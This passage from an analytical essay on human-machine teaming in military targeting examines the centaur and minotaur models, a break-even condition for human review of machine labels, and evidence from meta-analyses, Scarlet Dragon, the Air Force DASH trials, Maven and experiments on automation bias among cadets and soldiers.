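Only some of these designs are fully autonomous, if that means no person approves the particular target before the attack. A person does approve it under verification, and also when a weapon only completes an attack on a target someone has picked. Adding a machine veto does not change whether a design is fully autonomous, since a veto can only prevent attacks. Setting limits before launch leaves a weapon fully autonomous, however careful the limits are. Deveraux does not claim otherwise, and uses the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons for the systems he has in mind. Variable control is fully autonomous in missions where the rules let a weapon attack without approval. Command and handling can work with or without approval, though both proposals are meant to cover machines that act without it.

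Critics would not all draw the line there. A tightly limited weapon might satisfy Heyns, especially if people could override it in practice. Article 36 would still object if the weapon targeted people. Blanchard and Bruun would count even a system whose targets an officer verifies as effectively autonomous if the officer only approved them passively. On their view, people would have to watch a system in use to classify it, not just read its design documents.

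### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke have a more basic objection to the centaur model. They expect many teams to be minotaurs instead, with a bull's head on a human body. The machine would do the thinking and people would do the physical work.

They start from the fact that tasks people find hard, such as chess and calculation, have turned out to be fairly easy for computers, while tasks children find easy, such as picking things up or walking across a muddy field, are still hard for robots. An army that wants to save human labour will therefore often find it easier to replace the officer who sets priorities than the soldier who loads the gun.

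Civilian companies already work this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what to fetch and where to find it, and people do the fetching. The software stores goods wherever saves the most time, so the workers couldn't find them without it. Long-distance lorry drivers follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors monitor their speed and driving.

Sparrow and Henschke think the same could easily happen in an artillery battery, where soldiers would tow, position and load the guns while software chose the targets and perhaps also aimed and fired. It might later happen in the infantry too. The US Army has been developing a headset that displays tactical information, and has asked companies for software that would detect targets and help plan missions. The army describes this software as an assistant, but Sparrow and Henschke doubt it will remain one.

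They argue that a machine's advice turns into orders. They expect automation bias, especially once a machine has proved generally reliable. A soldier behind a wall also has less information than a program that combines pictures from several drones. If the program marks a man as a threat and the soldier disagrees, he may be putting his comrades in danger. After a few such incidents his commanders will expect him to follow the advice, which puts the machine in charge even if nobody announces it.

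Competition for speed pushes armies in this direction, just as it pushes them towards autonomous weapons. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM and Phalanx may already be minotaurs, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. If so, one of Scharre's examples is a counterexample.

They do not think this would be simply bad. A minotaur might prevent soldiers from firing on their own side, and find enemy weapons before they could be used. A country fighting for a just cause has strong reasons to want the more effective army. But Kant held that people must never treat others merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. Also, in one political tradition, people are unfree if they live under somebody's arbitrary power, and a machine cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that makes power less arbitrary.

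Sparrow and Henschke admit that both complaints also apply to human generals, who send soldiers to their deaths without asking them. They still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine make that decision. They add that anyone who shares this feeling will have difficulty defending autonomous weapons, because it would be strange if a machine could permissibly kill people but not give them orders.

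The warehouse comparison is the least convincing part of the argument. Amazon's software assigns the goods their locations and records them, and no competitor is hiding the goods or disguising one product as another. Sparrow and Henschke reply that context will often make targeting manageable, since in some battles every tank or submarine in an area may be a lawful target. This is plausible at sea but much less so in a village, where the hard part is deciding who is a fighter.

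They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn. A squad that takes directions from a program may look like a minotaur, but if a human captain decides what the program is for, the company as a whole may look like a centaur. This weakens their prediction that machines will be in charge, but it does little to protect the farmer. His life depends on whether anyone questions the label on his truck, and a captain who set the program's goals last week won't question it.

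In the podcast, Scharre accepted most of this. He called the paper compelling and agreed that physical work had proved harder to automate than many people had expected. He noted that programs now beat people at computer games in which both sides have identical units, so the programs' advantage must lie in making decisions, which is the human's role in the centaur image.

He answered that armies still have a choice. When only accuracy and reliability matter for a task, he said, people should hand it over once machines do it better. Other tasks may require human judgement even if a machine could perform them, because people ought to be responsible for them. In his view, decisions about the use of force are the essence of the military profession, and many officers do not want to give them up. He compared the choice to facial recognition, which China and the United States use very differently.

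He also doubted that change would come quickly. He said AI made up only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, despite all the speeches about it. He thought armies would hesitate to follow a machine whose moves were strange and hard to understand, even if the moves usually worked.

Sparrow had some support for this last point. When he asked people who said machines would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few were willing. But he warned that generals who stop making decisions will lose the skill, so an army may be unable to return to human decision-making later. He also asked who would join an army to serve as fodder for machines.

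Scharre's answer is partly right, because Sparrow and Henschke made a prediction, and people can sometimes prevent what they have predicted. But the choice is harder than the one about facial recognition, because a government can use less of that technology without risking defeat in a war. Scharre himself said that a country that neglects its defence could cease to exist. His point about slowness has also become less convincing since 2023, judging by the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026.

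Armies have a selfish reason to keep control, which may persuade them more than professional ethics does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked how a government could limit or end a war machines were fighting at superhuman speed. He had no good answer and did not think anyone else did.

Scharre also noted that human chess players eventually stopped being useful as partners to chess programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had promoted centaur chess, now writes of a "shepherd" who chooses the right program for a job and leaves it to work. In targeting, a shepherd would be an officer who chooses a suitable weapon and launches it without approving each target. Most critics would call that full autonomy, so Scharre's case for sharing the decision depends on people continuing to catch mistakes that the machine misses.

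## Whether a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone

An officer who reviews a machine's targeting calls will correct some of its mistakes, but will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Scharre's case for teams holds only if the corrections improve accuracy more than the mistaken overrulings reduce it. How good the officer has to be depends on how accurate the machine is on its own.

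### The break-even condition

Suppose software labels every vehicle in a valley as either a rocket launcher or not, and an officer has the final say. The software is right in a share q of cases. The officer corrects a share c of its wrong labels and overturns a share w of its right ones. With only two labels to choose from, every change he makes turns a wrong label into a right one or the reverse. His review therefore adds (1 − q) × c to the share of correct labels and takes away q × w. The team beats the machine only if the first amount is larger, which means:

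c/w > q/(1 − q)

If the machine is right 60 percent of the time, the officer improves accuracy as long as he is more than 1.5 times as likely to change a wrong label as a right one. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, he has to be more than 19 times as likely. In 1,000 labels, that machine makes 50 mistakes. An officer who corrects half of them gains 25 correct labels, but he loses that gain if he also overturns 25 of the 950 right ones, or just 2.6 percent.

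So an officer who improves the accuracy of a poor machine can reduce that of a good one, even if he is just as careful. Heller's view that people should be out of the loop once weapons are trustworthy amounts to a prediction that c/w will then be lower than q/(1 − q). The officer might keep c/w high enough if he has separate evidence about the truck, but he probably won't reach a ratio of 19 by looking at the same blurred picture as the software.

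The condition gives all mistakes equal weight, but some targeting mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the officer reviews only proposals to attack, 95 percent of which are right, and the army thinks killing a farmer is as bad as letting ten launchers escape. The ratio he needs drops from 19 to 1.9. On a ship, letting one missile through might be ten times as bad as firing at a flock of birds, which would raise the ratio to 190. A check that is clearly worth having in the valley could therefore do more harm than good on the ship, even if the software is equally accurate.

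The condition also compares the team only with the machine, so a team that beats the machine can still do worse than the officer alone.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 objects in the valley, and 100 are lawful targets. Working alone, the officer marks 85 of the lawful targets and wrongly marks 45 other objects. The machine alone marks 90 lawful targets and wrongly marks 72 other objects. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens when the two work together in different ways.

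| Arrangement | Lawful targets marked | Other objects wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 85 | 45 |
| Machine alone | 90 | 72 |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 76.5 | 3.6 |
| Officer approves every correct mark and 80 percent of the false ones | 90 | 57.6 |

The third row is the best case for shared targeting. The officer accepts 85 percent of lawful targets and 5 percent of everything else, so he approves 76.5 of the machine's 90 correct marks and 3.6 of its 72 false ones. Compared with the officer alone, wrongful marks fall by more than 90 percent, but the pair misses between eight and nine launchers that he would have found by himself.

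This depends on the errors being independent, meaning that a truck that has fooled the machine is no more likely to fool the officer than any other harmless truck is. But long pipes under a tarpaulin look like rockets to both people and software, and the officer and the machine may be working from the same image. In the extreme case, every object that fools the officer also fools the machine, and the machine finds every launcher that he finds. Requiring both to agree would then produce 85 correct marks and 45 wrong ones, the same as the officer alone.

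In the fourth row, the officer sees the machine's label first and tends to believe it. If he approves 80 percent of the machine's wrongful marks, 57.6 get through, about 13 more than he would make alone, but the team also finds five more launchers than he would. Its missed launchers and wrongful marks total 67.6, compared with 82 for the machine alone and 60 for the officer alone. If he approves more than 62.5 percent of the machine's 72 wrongful marks, the team puts civilians at greater risk than he would alone, because more than 45 get through, and 45 is the number he makes without the machine.

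An army could keep the two judgements independent by having the officer record his own view before he sees the label, ideally using different evidence. However, this takes time, and armies usually buy the software to save time.

Even in the best case, if software allows the same staff to examine more objects, the number of wrongful marks grows in proportion. At 3.6 per thousand objects, wrongful marks reach the officer's original 45 once the team examines 12.5 times as many objects. The total risk to civilians is then no lower than before, and any further growth increases it. A commander would still reasonably call the result a great success, because the team has found about 956 lawful targets instead of 85.

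That calculation assumes that one object in ten is a lawful target everywhere. A wider search will often include places with fewer launchers. If only 10 objects in 1,000 are lawful targets, the same careful team marks 7.65 of them and 3.96 harmless objects, so about a third of its marks are wrong, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the original valley. An army that tests a team where the enemy is plentiful will therefore overestimate how often the team's marks are right where targets are scarcer.

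### Experiments in other fields

Researchers have tested many human-machine teams, mostly on civilian tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. They expressed the 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

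On average, human-machine teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but they fell short of whichever was better, the person or the machine, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If accuracy on the task were all that mattered, the experimenters would on average have done better to use the stronger partner alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed the people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Results also varied by task. On decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On tasks where participants created something, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better, but the gain of 0.19 was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

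One of the pooled experiments shows the split. It used the same screen layout and drew participants from the same pool for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was 73 percent accurate on both. On the reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the break-even ratio was 2.7 on both. The participants exceeded it on the birds, where they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes, but not on the reviews.

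Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, though a natural one. If it is right, an officer asked to catch a very accurate weapon's mistakes would be least able to recognise them where the weapon most outperforms him.

One fair objection to judging teams against the better partner is that an army may not know in advance which partner that will be. The software may be more accurate than the person in summer and less accurate in snow. With the hotel reviews, the team finished only four points behind the better partner and 14 ahead of the worse one. A commander who could not tell which partner was better might sensibly accept that small shortfall to avoid relying on the worse one. The objection is much weaker where extensive testing has already shown which partner is more accurate under the conditions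 he expects.

The experiments also tested a narrow range of designs. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, as an officer does when verifying a proposed target. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The teams in those experiments slightly outperformed the stronger partner, by 0.22, but there were only four results, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The pooled loss is therefore much stronger evidence against verification than against a weapon that can abort a strike on an ambulance or one that only steers itself to a chosen building.

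The participants did not closely resemble targeting staff either. They included doctors, students and people paid to do small online tasks, and few if any of them faced an opponent who was trying to deceive them. The results also varied so much that the average is a weak predictor of the result in any new case.

#### The 2026 update

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, and reached nearly the same answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

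AI models have improved a lot since 2023, but this did not help the teams catch up, perhaps because a better machine also raises the standard the team has to beat.

Two findings go beyond the earlier analysis. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, whether compared with people alone or with the stronger partner. People also gained more from an AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments, because they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result on dividing the work is in the same direction as the small one from 2024, so it is probably the more useful lead for weapon designers.

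AI agents carried out almost all of this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a model from a different company check another 30. The model's decisions matched 90 percent of the original ones on which abstracts to keep and 83 percent on which full papers to include, and it found no errors in the numbers it checked. These results are reassuring, but the researchers call their own checks a sanity check. They also left out simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, so the update probably applies better to software that drafts attack plans than to software that labels trucks.

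Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done at least as well without them. Military trials often don't test the AI alone either.

### Scarlet Dragon

One military result does include all three scores. In 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps said in a talk reported by MeriTalk (2024) that the original aim was to use AI to find possible targets in wide-area surveillance data and pass them digitally to whoever would shoot. The software grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise people and objects in intelligence imagery.

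At an online event in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI-enabled targeting, described a recent test. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he put the precision of the AI alone at 44 percent and that of people alone at about 85 percent. When people used the AI to find where to look, their precision exceeded 95 percent. The work also took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320, because an analyst no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery unaided.

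These figures come from spoken remarks by an officer in charge of the programme. The magazine's account doesn't include the number or type of objects, how the right answers were determined, or how many real targets the team missed. Without those details, the figures still need checking and shouldn't be treated as a measured result.

O'Callaghan's figures are at least believable. Precision normally means the share of marks that are correct. Suppose the officer from the invented example, who accepts 85 percent of lawful targets and 5 percent of other objects, checks the marks of a machine with 44 percent precision. If his errors are independent of the machine's, 93 percent of the marks he approves will be correct. A careful check can therefore bring even a fairly bad machine close to O'Callaghan's figure. The pattern also fits the civilian experiments, in which teams did best when people were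 better than the AI.

But a team can have high precision and still miss most of the targets. A team that marked only the 20 most obvious launchers in the valley and overlooked the other 80 could still score 95 percent. This matters here because the analysts looked where the AI pointed and had less reason to look elsewhere.

The result is also a poor guide to how well review would work with better software. When 44 percent of a machine's proposals are right, the break-even ratio is only about 0.8, so almost any sensible review improves on the machine alone. If the corps switched to software that was right 95 percent of the time, it would need reviewers who were far better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and the 2021 test does not show that its reviewers were that good.

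Analysts who use the time saved to mark more targets can also make more errors in total, even if a smaller share of their marks are wrong. At the speed O'Callaghan described, they could mark about 533 targets in the time they used to need for 100. At 95 percent precision, about 27 of those marks would be wrong, compared with 15 of the original 100. O'Callaghan said AI was enabling the army "to conduct more targeting" as well as to conduct it faster. If the corps instead spent the extra four hours checking the same 100 targets more carefully, the number of errors would fall along with the error rate.

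### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has run a more systematic series of trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each trial lasts about two weeks in Las Vegas, where companies and military programmers write software for one type of decision and air battle managers try it out in a simulated war.

In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked with software from four companies and a military team. The software suggested which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking or rescuing it. The battle managers first played a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the teams' average decision time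 fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions.

Part of this gain may come from practice, since the battle managers always worked without the software first. Half the crews could have used it in the first scenario and half in the second, which would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force group behind the trial, said that the machine's errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, software that handled more than twice as many problems also made more than twice as many mistakes.

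The second trial, in summer 2025, had seven teams of developers, and the task was to match the best available weapon to an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. It was only as accurate as they were, although the article's title refers to a boost in accuracy. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 percent.

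Major General Robert Claude, who took part, was more cautious than the press release. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the algorithm's plans would have worked. He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He expected to need a human in the loop to catch such errors for the foreseeable future.

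The published figures are not very consistent. Eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as describing a 16-fold increase in speed. Ten plans instead of three is about three times as many, not 30 times. The officers may have been describing different software or different parts of the work.

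The number of options is a doubtful measure of success. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one problem's options. In practice he would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of options.

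The third trial, in September 2025, added British operators and the harder task of planning whole sequences of actions, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and electronic support it would need. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best software took under a minute and scored 97 percent.

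That compares the best of several machines with typical people, which favors the machines. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Clouds had caused the error that Claude described a few months earlier, so a high score in a trial with limited weather is weak evidence that the developers have fixed it.

More importantly, Henley gives no score for plans that a person and the software produced together. If the software really is right 97 percent of the time, the break-even ratio is about 32. People whose own plans fail half the time might still reach it, because checking a plan is often much easier than making one. A battle manager who could never have devised the route may see at once that the tanker aircraft is in the wrong place. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the software's output "about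 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Perhaps she and her colleagues turned these into very good plans, but only a score for the finished plans could show that.

To answer the question, a trial would give the same scenarios to people alone, to the software alone and to both together, using either different crews for each condition or the same crews in a varied order. It would count bad plans approved as well as good plans produced. The Air Force already has most of what it needs for such a trial, so it could add the missing comparison fairly easily.

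The trials of 2026 have tested more complicated arrangements. One, called MASH, combined software from the first three trials and used Space Force members as operators, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork. In the latest DASH trial, a Space Force member led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the lead scientist saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for accuracy or speed. A separate four-day Air Force exercise in 2025 compared operators' own target decisions with decisions based on AI recommendations. TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI*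 (2025) says only that the comparison "highlighted the complementary strengths" of people and machines.

DASH has also mostly tested what happens after someone has identified the target. A plan to destroy the truck behind the farmhouse could be viable and tactically valid and still kill a farmer with a load of pipes. Scarlet Dragon's numbers, though weaker than DASH's, are therefore more relevant to distinction.

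Proportionality is even harder to test, because there is no agreed answer to score a team against. Maathuis and Cools (2025) used a simulation to study it in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. In their imagined scenario, a person and an AI weigh a cyberattack that would target air defences in a coastal city but might also cut off hospital data links. Maathuis and Cools assigned starting values to factors such as the person's expertise, the AI's competence and the trust between them, and wrote equations for how each affects the others.

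In the first half hour of the simulation, the human and the AI learned from each other, and the expected military advantage slightly outweighed the expected harm. Then uncertainty caused trust to collapse, the AI lost its authority, and the expected harm outweighed the advantage. But the military advantage in this model partly depends on how much authority the AI has, so removing that authority was bound to make the attack look worse. The simulation can help readers think about how a team might break down under pressure, but it provides no evidence about how accurately real teams judge civilian harm.

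### Twenty soldiers in place of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets a much smaller staff handle targeting with comparable efficiency. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through Scarlet Dragon. The study's benchmark was the American cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war, which it describes as widely considered the most efficient in US military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The US-based Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that the corps achieved comparable efficiency in recent exercises with 20 soldiers.

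News sites have sometimes made the claim stronger. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that the 20 soldiers manage "the same workload" as the 2,000. Comparable efficiency in an exercise is a more modest achievement than doing the same work in a war, where the enemy hides, deceives and fights back. The comparison also spans about two decades. According to Army Times, the CSET study describes targeting without Maven as a manual process, from collecting data to seeking permission and matching munitions. Putting those steps on one shared screen would greatly reduce the number of people needed, even if the software never recognised a target.

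These efficiency figures don't show whether the 20 soldiers chose targets more accurately than the 2,000 did. The smaller cell may have been more accurate, because information gets lost between offices, as it did when American pilots shot down American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, or less accurate, because a cell of 2,000 has many more people who could recognise a mistake. Maven has since helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy either.

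The planned pace is worrying, however. The goal, according to the CSET study quoted in Army Times, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander making them all alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 soldiers shared them equally, they would have 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice that a target is obviously mislabeled but hardly enough to find out who is inside a farmhouse. Not every tactical decision is a decision to attack, but if even one in ten were, there would be 100 decisions to attack an hour.

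If Maven really frees 1,980 people, an army could keep 200 of them to check targets against separate evidence before anyone approves an attack. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a checker would have 12 minutes for each one, and the headquarters would still need only about a ninth of the staff it had in Iraq.

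## Experiments on how people respond to machine advice about targets

Whether an officer's review reaches the break-even ratio depends on how he responds to the machine's advice. Many critics expect him to correct very few of its mistakes because of automation bias, which psychologists have found in people who use automated advice in other fields. But psychologists have also found algorithm aversion, and until recently hardly anyone had tested which is more common when the advice is about whom to attack. The experiments that now exist seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things.

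### Soldiers who preferred a human source

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close copy of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using information that came sometimes from the software and sometimes from human intelligence officers.

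Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The study found no evidence of automation bias. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, adds that participants evaluated the software's recommendations more thoughtfully when the software included features that explained them.

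This study provides the most realistic evidence so far, because the participants were military personnel and the software resembled a real system. It counts against the common assumption that an officer will approve whatever the machine proposes. Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it has nearly become conventional wisdom, though he also warns that the evidence comes from a single study with clear limits. He worries more that such software will lead armies to attack many more lawful targets.

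Both accounts give the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how much it would matter in practice. The comparison is also relative, and people can trust software less than they trust intelligence officers while still trusting both too much. Suppose a headquarters proposes 100 strikes, of which only 60 are lawful. Participants approve 90 if they think the proposals came from officers and 80 if they think they came from software. By the study's measure they are averse to the algorithm, yet they approved at least 20 unlawful strikes on its advice.

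"Algorithm aversion" here means approving fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a person's, which is not quite the same as rejecting the machine's advice when it is right. An officer who refuses a strike saves the twenty people next door if the software has mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher. If the launcher is real and about to fire on a town, his refusal could lead to deaths there. Approval rates alone can't show which kind of strike the participants were turning down.

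### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both mistakes in the same task. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, selecting only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, to match the cadets.

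Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. A guide showed three features to look for: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still going on. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

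The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analysed, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups failed to follow the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

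These percentages are easy to misread. The cadets' 3.9 percent is 20 trials out of 516. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, which would be roughly 520 of the easier ones. So the 516 trials appear to be all those with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and an automation-bias error was impossible.

A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. It estimates that cadets gave in to the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), while civilians still gave in about twice as often, 18.2 percent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). These figures better measure how often a wrong recommendation changes someone's mind.

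The 45 percent figure has a bigger problem, because it implies that the cadets rejected an implausibly large share of the AI's good advice. For them, it is 229 of the same 516 trials. If the AI was right in about 258 of those, the cadets would have rejected nearly 90 percent of its good advice. The count probably includes every trial in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet left the answer alone.

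The rate at which cadets refused good advice should be calculated only from trials in which the AI was right and the cadet's first answer was wrong. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, 77 percent, there were about 59 such trials, and the cadets accepted the advice in 29 of them. Their first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, in which case they refused a larger share. The cadets may well have rejected a lot of good advice, but the published 45 percent doesn't measure how often they did.

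The cadets also paid attention to evidence about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time if the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent if testing was still going on, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The young civilians were not significantly sensitive to either. (A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as the text does, so the contrast is safer than the exact numbers.)

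Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. In the survey, more cadets than civilians worried about the dangers of AI, and fewer thought it was more accurate than people.

But the two groups differed in other ways. In the practice rounds the civilians were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' "bias" may have been a sensible response to being bad at the task. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill well. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the other factors were included, which is slight evidence against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

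The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. By 2025 many young people had used chatbots and seen them make confident mistakes, which few had done in 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is true of the task, but a person who has learned to be wary of AI will treat the same recommendation differently. They could settle this fairly cheaply by repeating the civilian survey now.

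The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, a kind of automation bias, because every participant answered before seeing any advice. An officer makes such an error by overlooking a family in the barn because the software did not flag them.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of experiments in 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. An earlier pilot study had suggested that AI labels influenced moral decisions on the battlefield, and the team wanted to check this with better controls. They found that the machine's advice made no detectable difference.

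Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. He watched twelve clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. He was to shoot only if he positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of a commercial image-recognition system, and the rest had no labels.

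In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear video. They made the correct decision in 78.6 percent of cases with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. These cadets were correct in 72.2 percent of cases with wrong labels, 69.4 percent with correct labels and 66.7 percent with none. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

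The cadets had the most trouble with an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' model, a cadet who saw a man in military clothing carrying this camera held his fire only 32 percent of the time when the video was clear but the software's label was wrong. A correct label did not detectably raise that rate, so cadets shot an unarmed man in many cases where heeding the software could have saved him. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also say that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

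In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two possible reasons why the cadets ignored the labels. The briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people may prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake.

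That distrust was reasonable, because the labels were right only about half the time, no better than chance. A real system with that record would never enter service, so the result is weak evidence of how cadets would treat software that was usually right.

The second round was also very small, with 27 cadets. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. A 17-point difference would be very important on a battlefield, but with so few cadets the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. Their finding that labels had no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that labels have no effect. They are right that the result gives little support to either the hopes or the fears about this kind of software.

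### Advice that nobody could check

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory whether it had been an enemy or an ally. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

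The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent followed it more often. A second experiment varied how human a virtual robot looked, and participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

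If the participants' first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the rest, the published figures imply that they abandoned about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. So they had some sense of when they were mistaken, but not nearly enough to make up for worthless advice.

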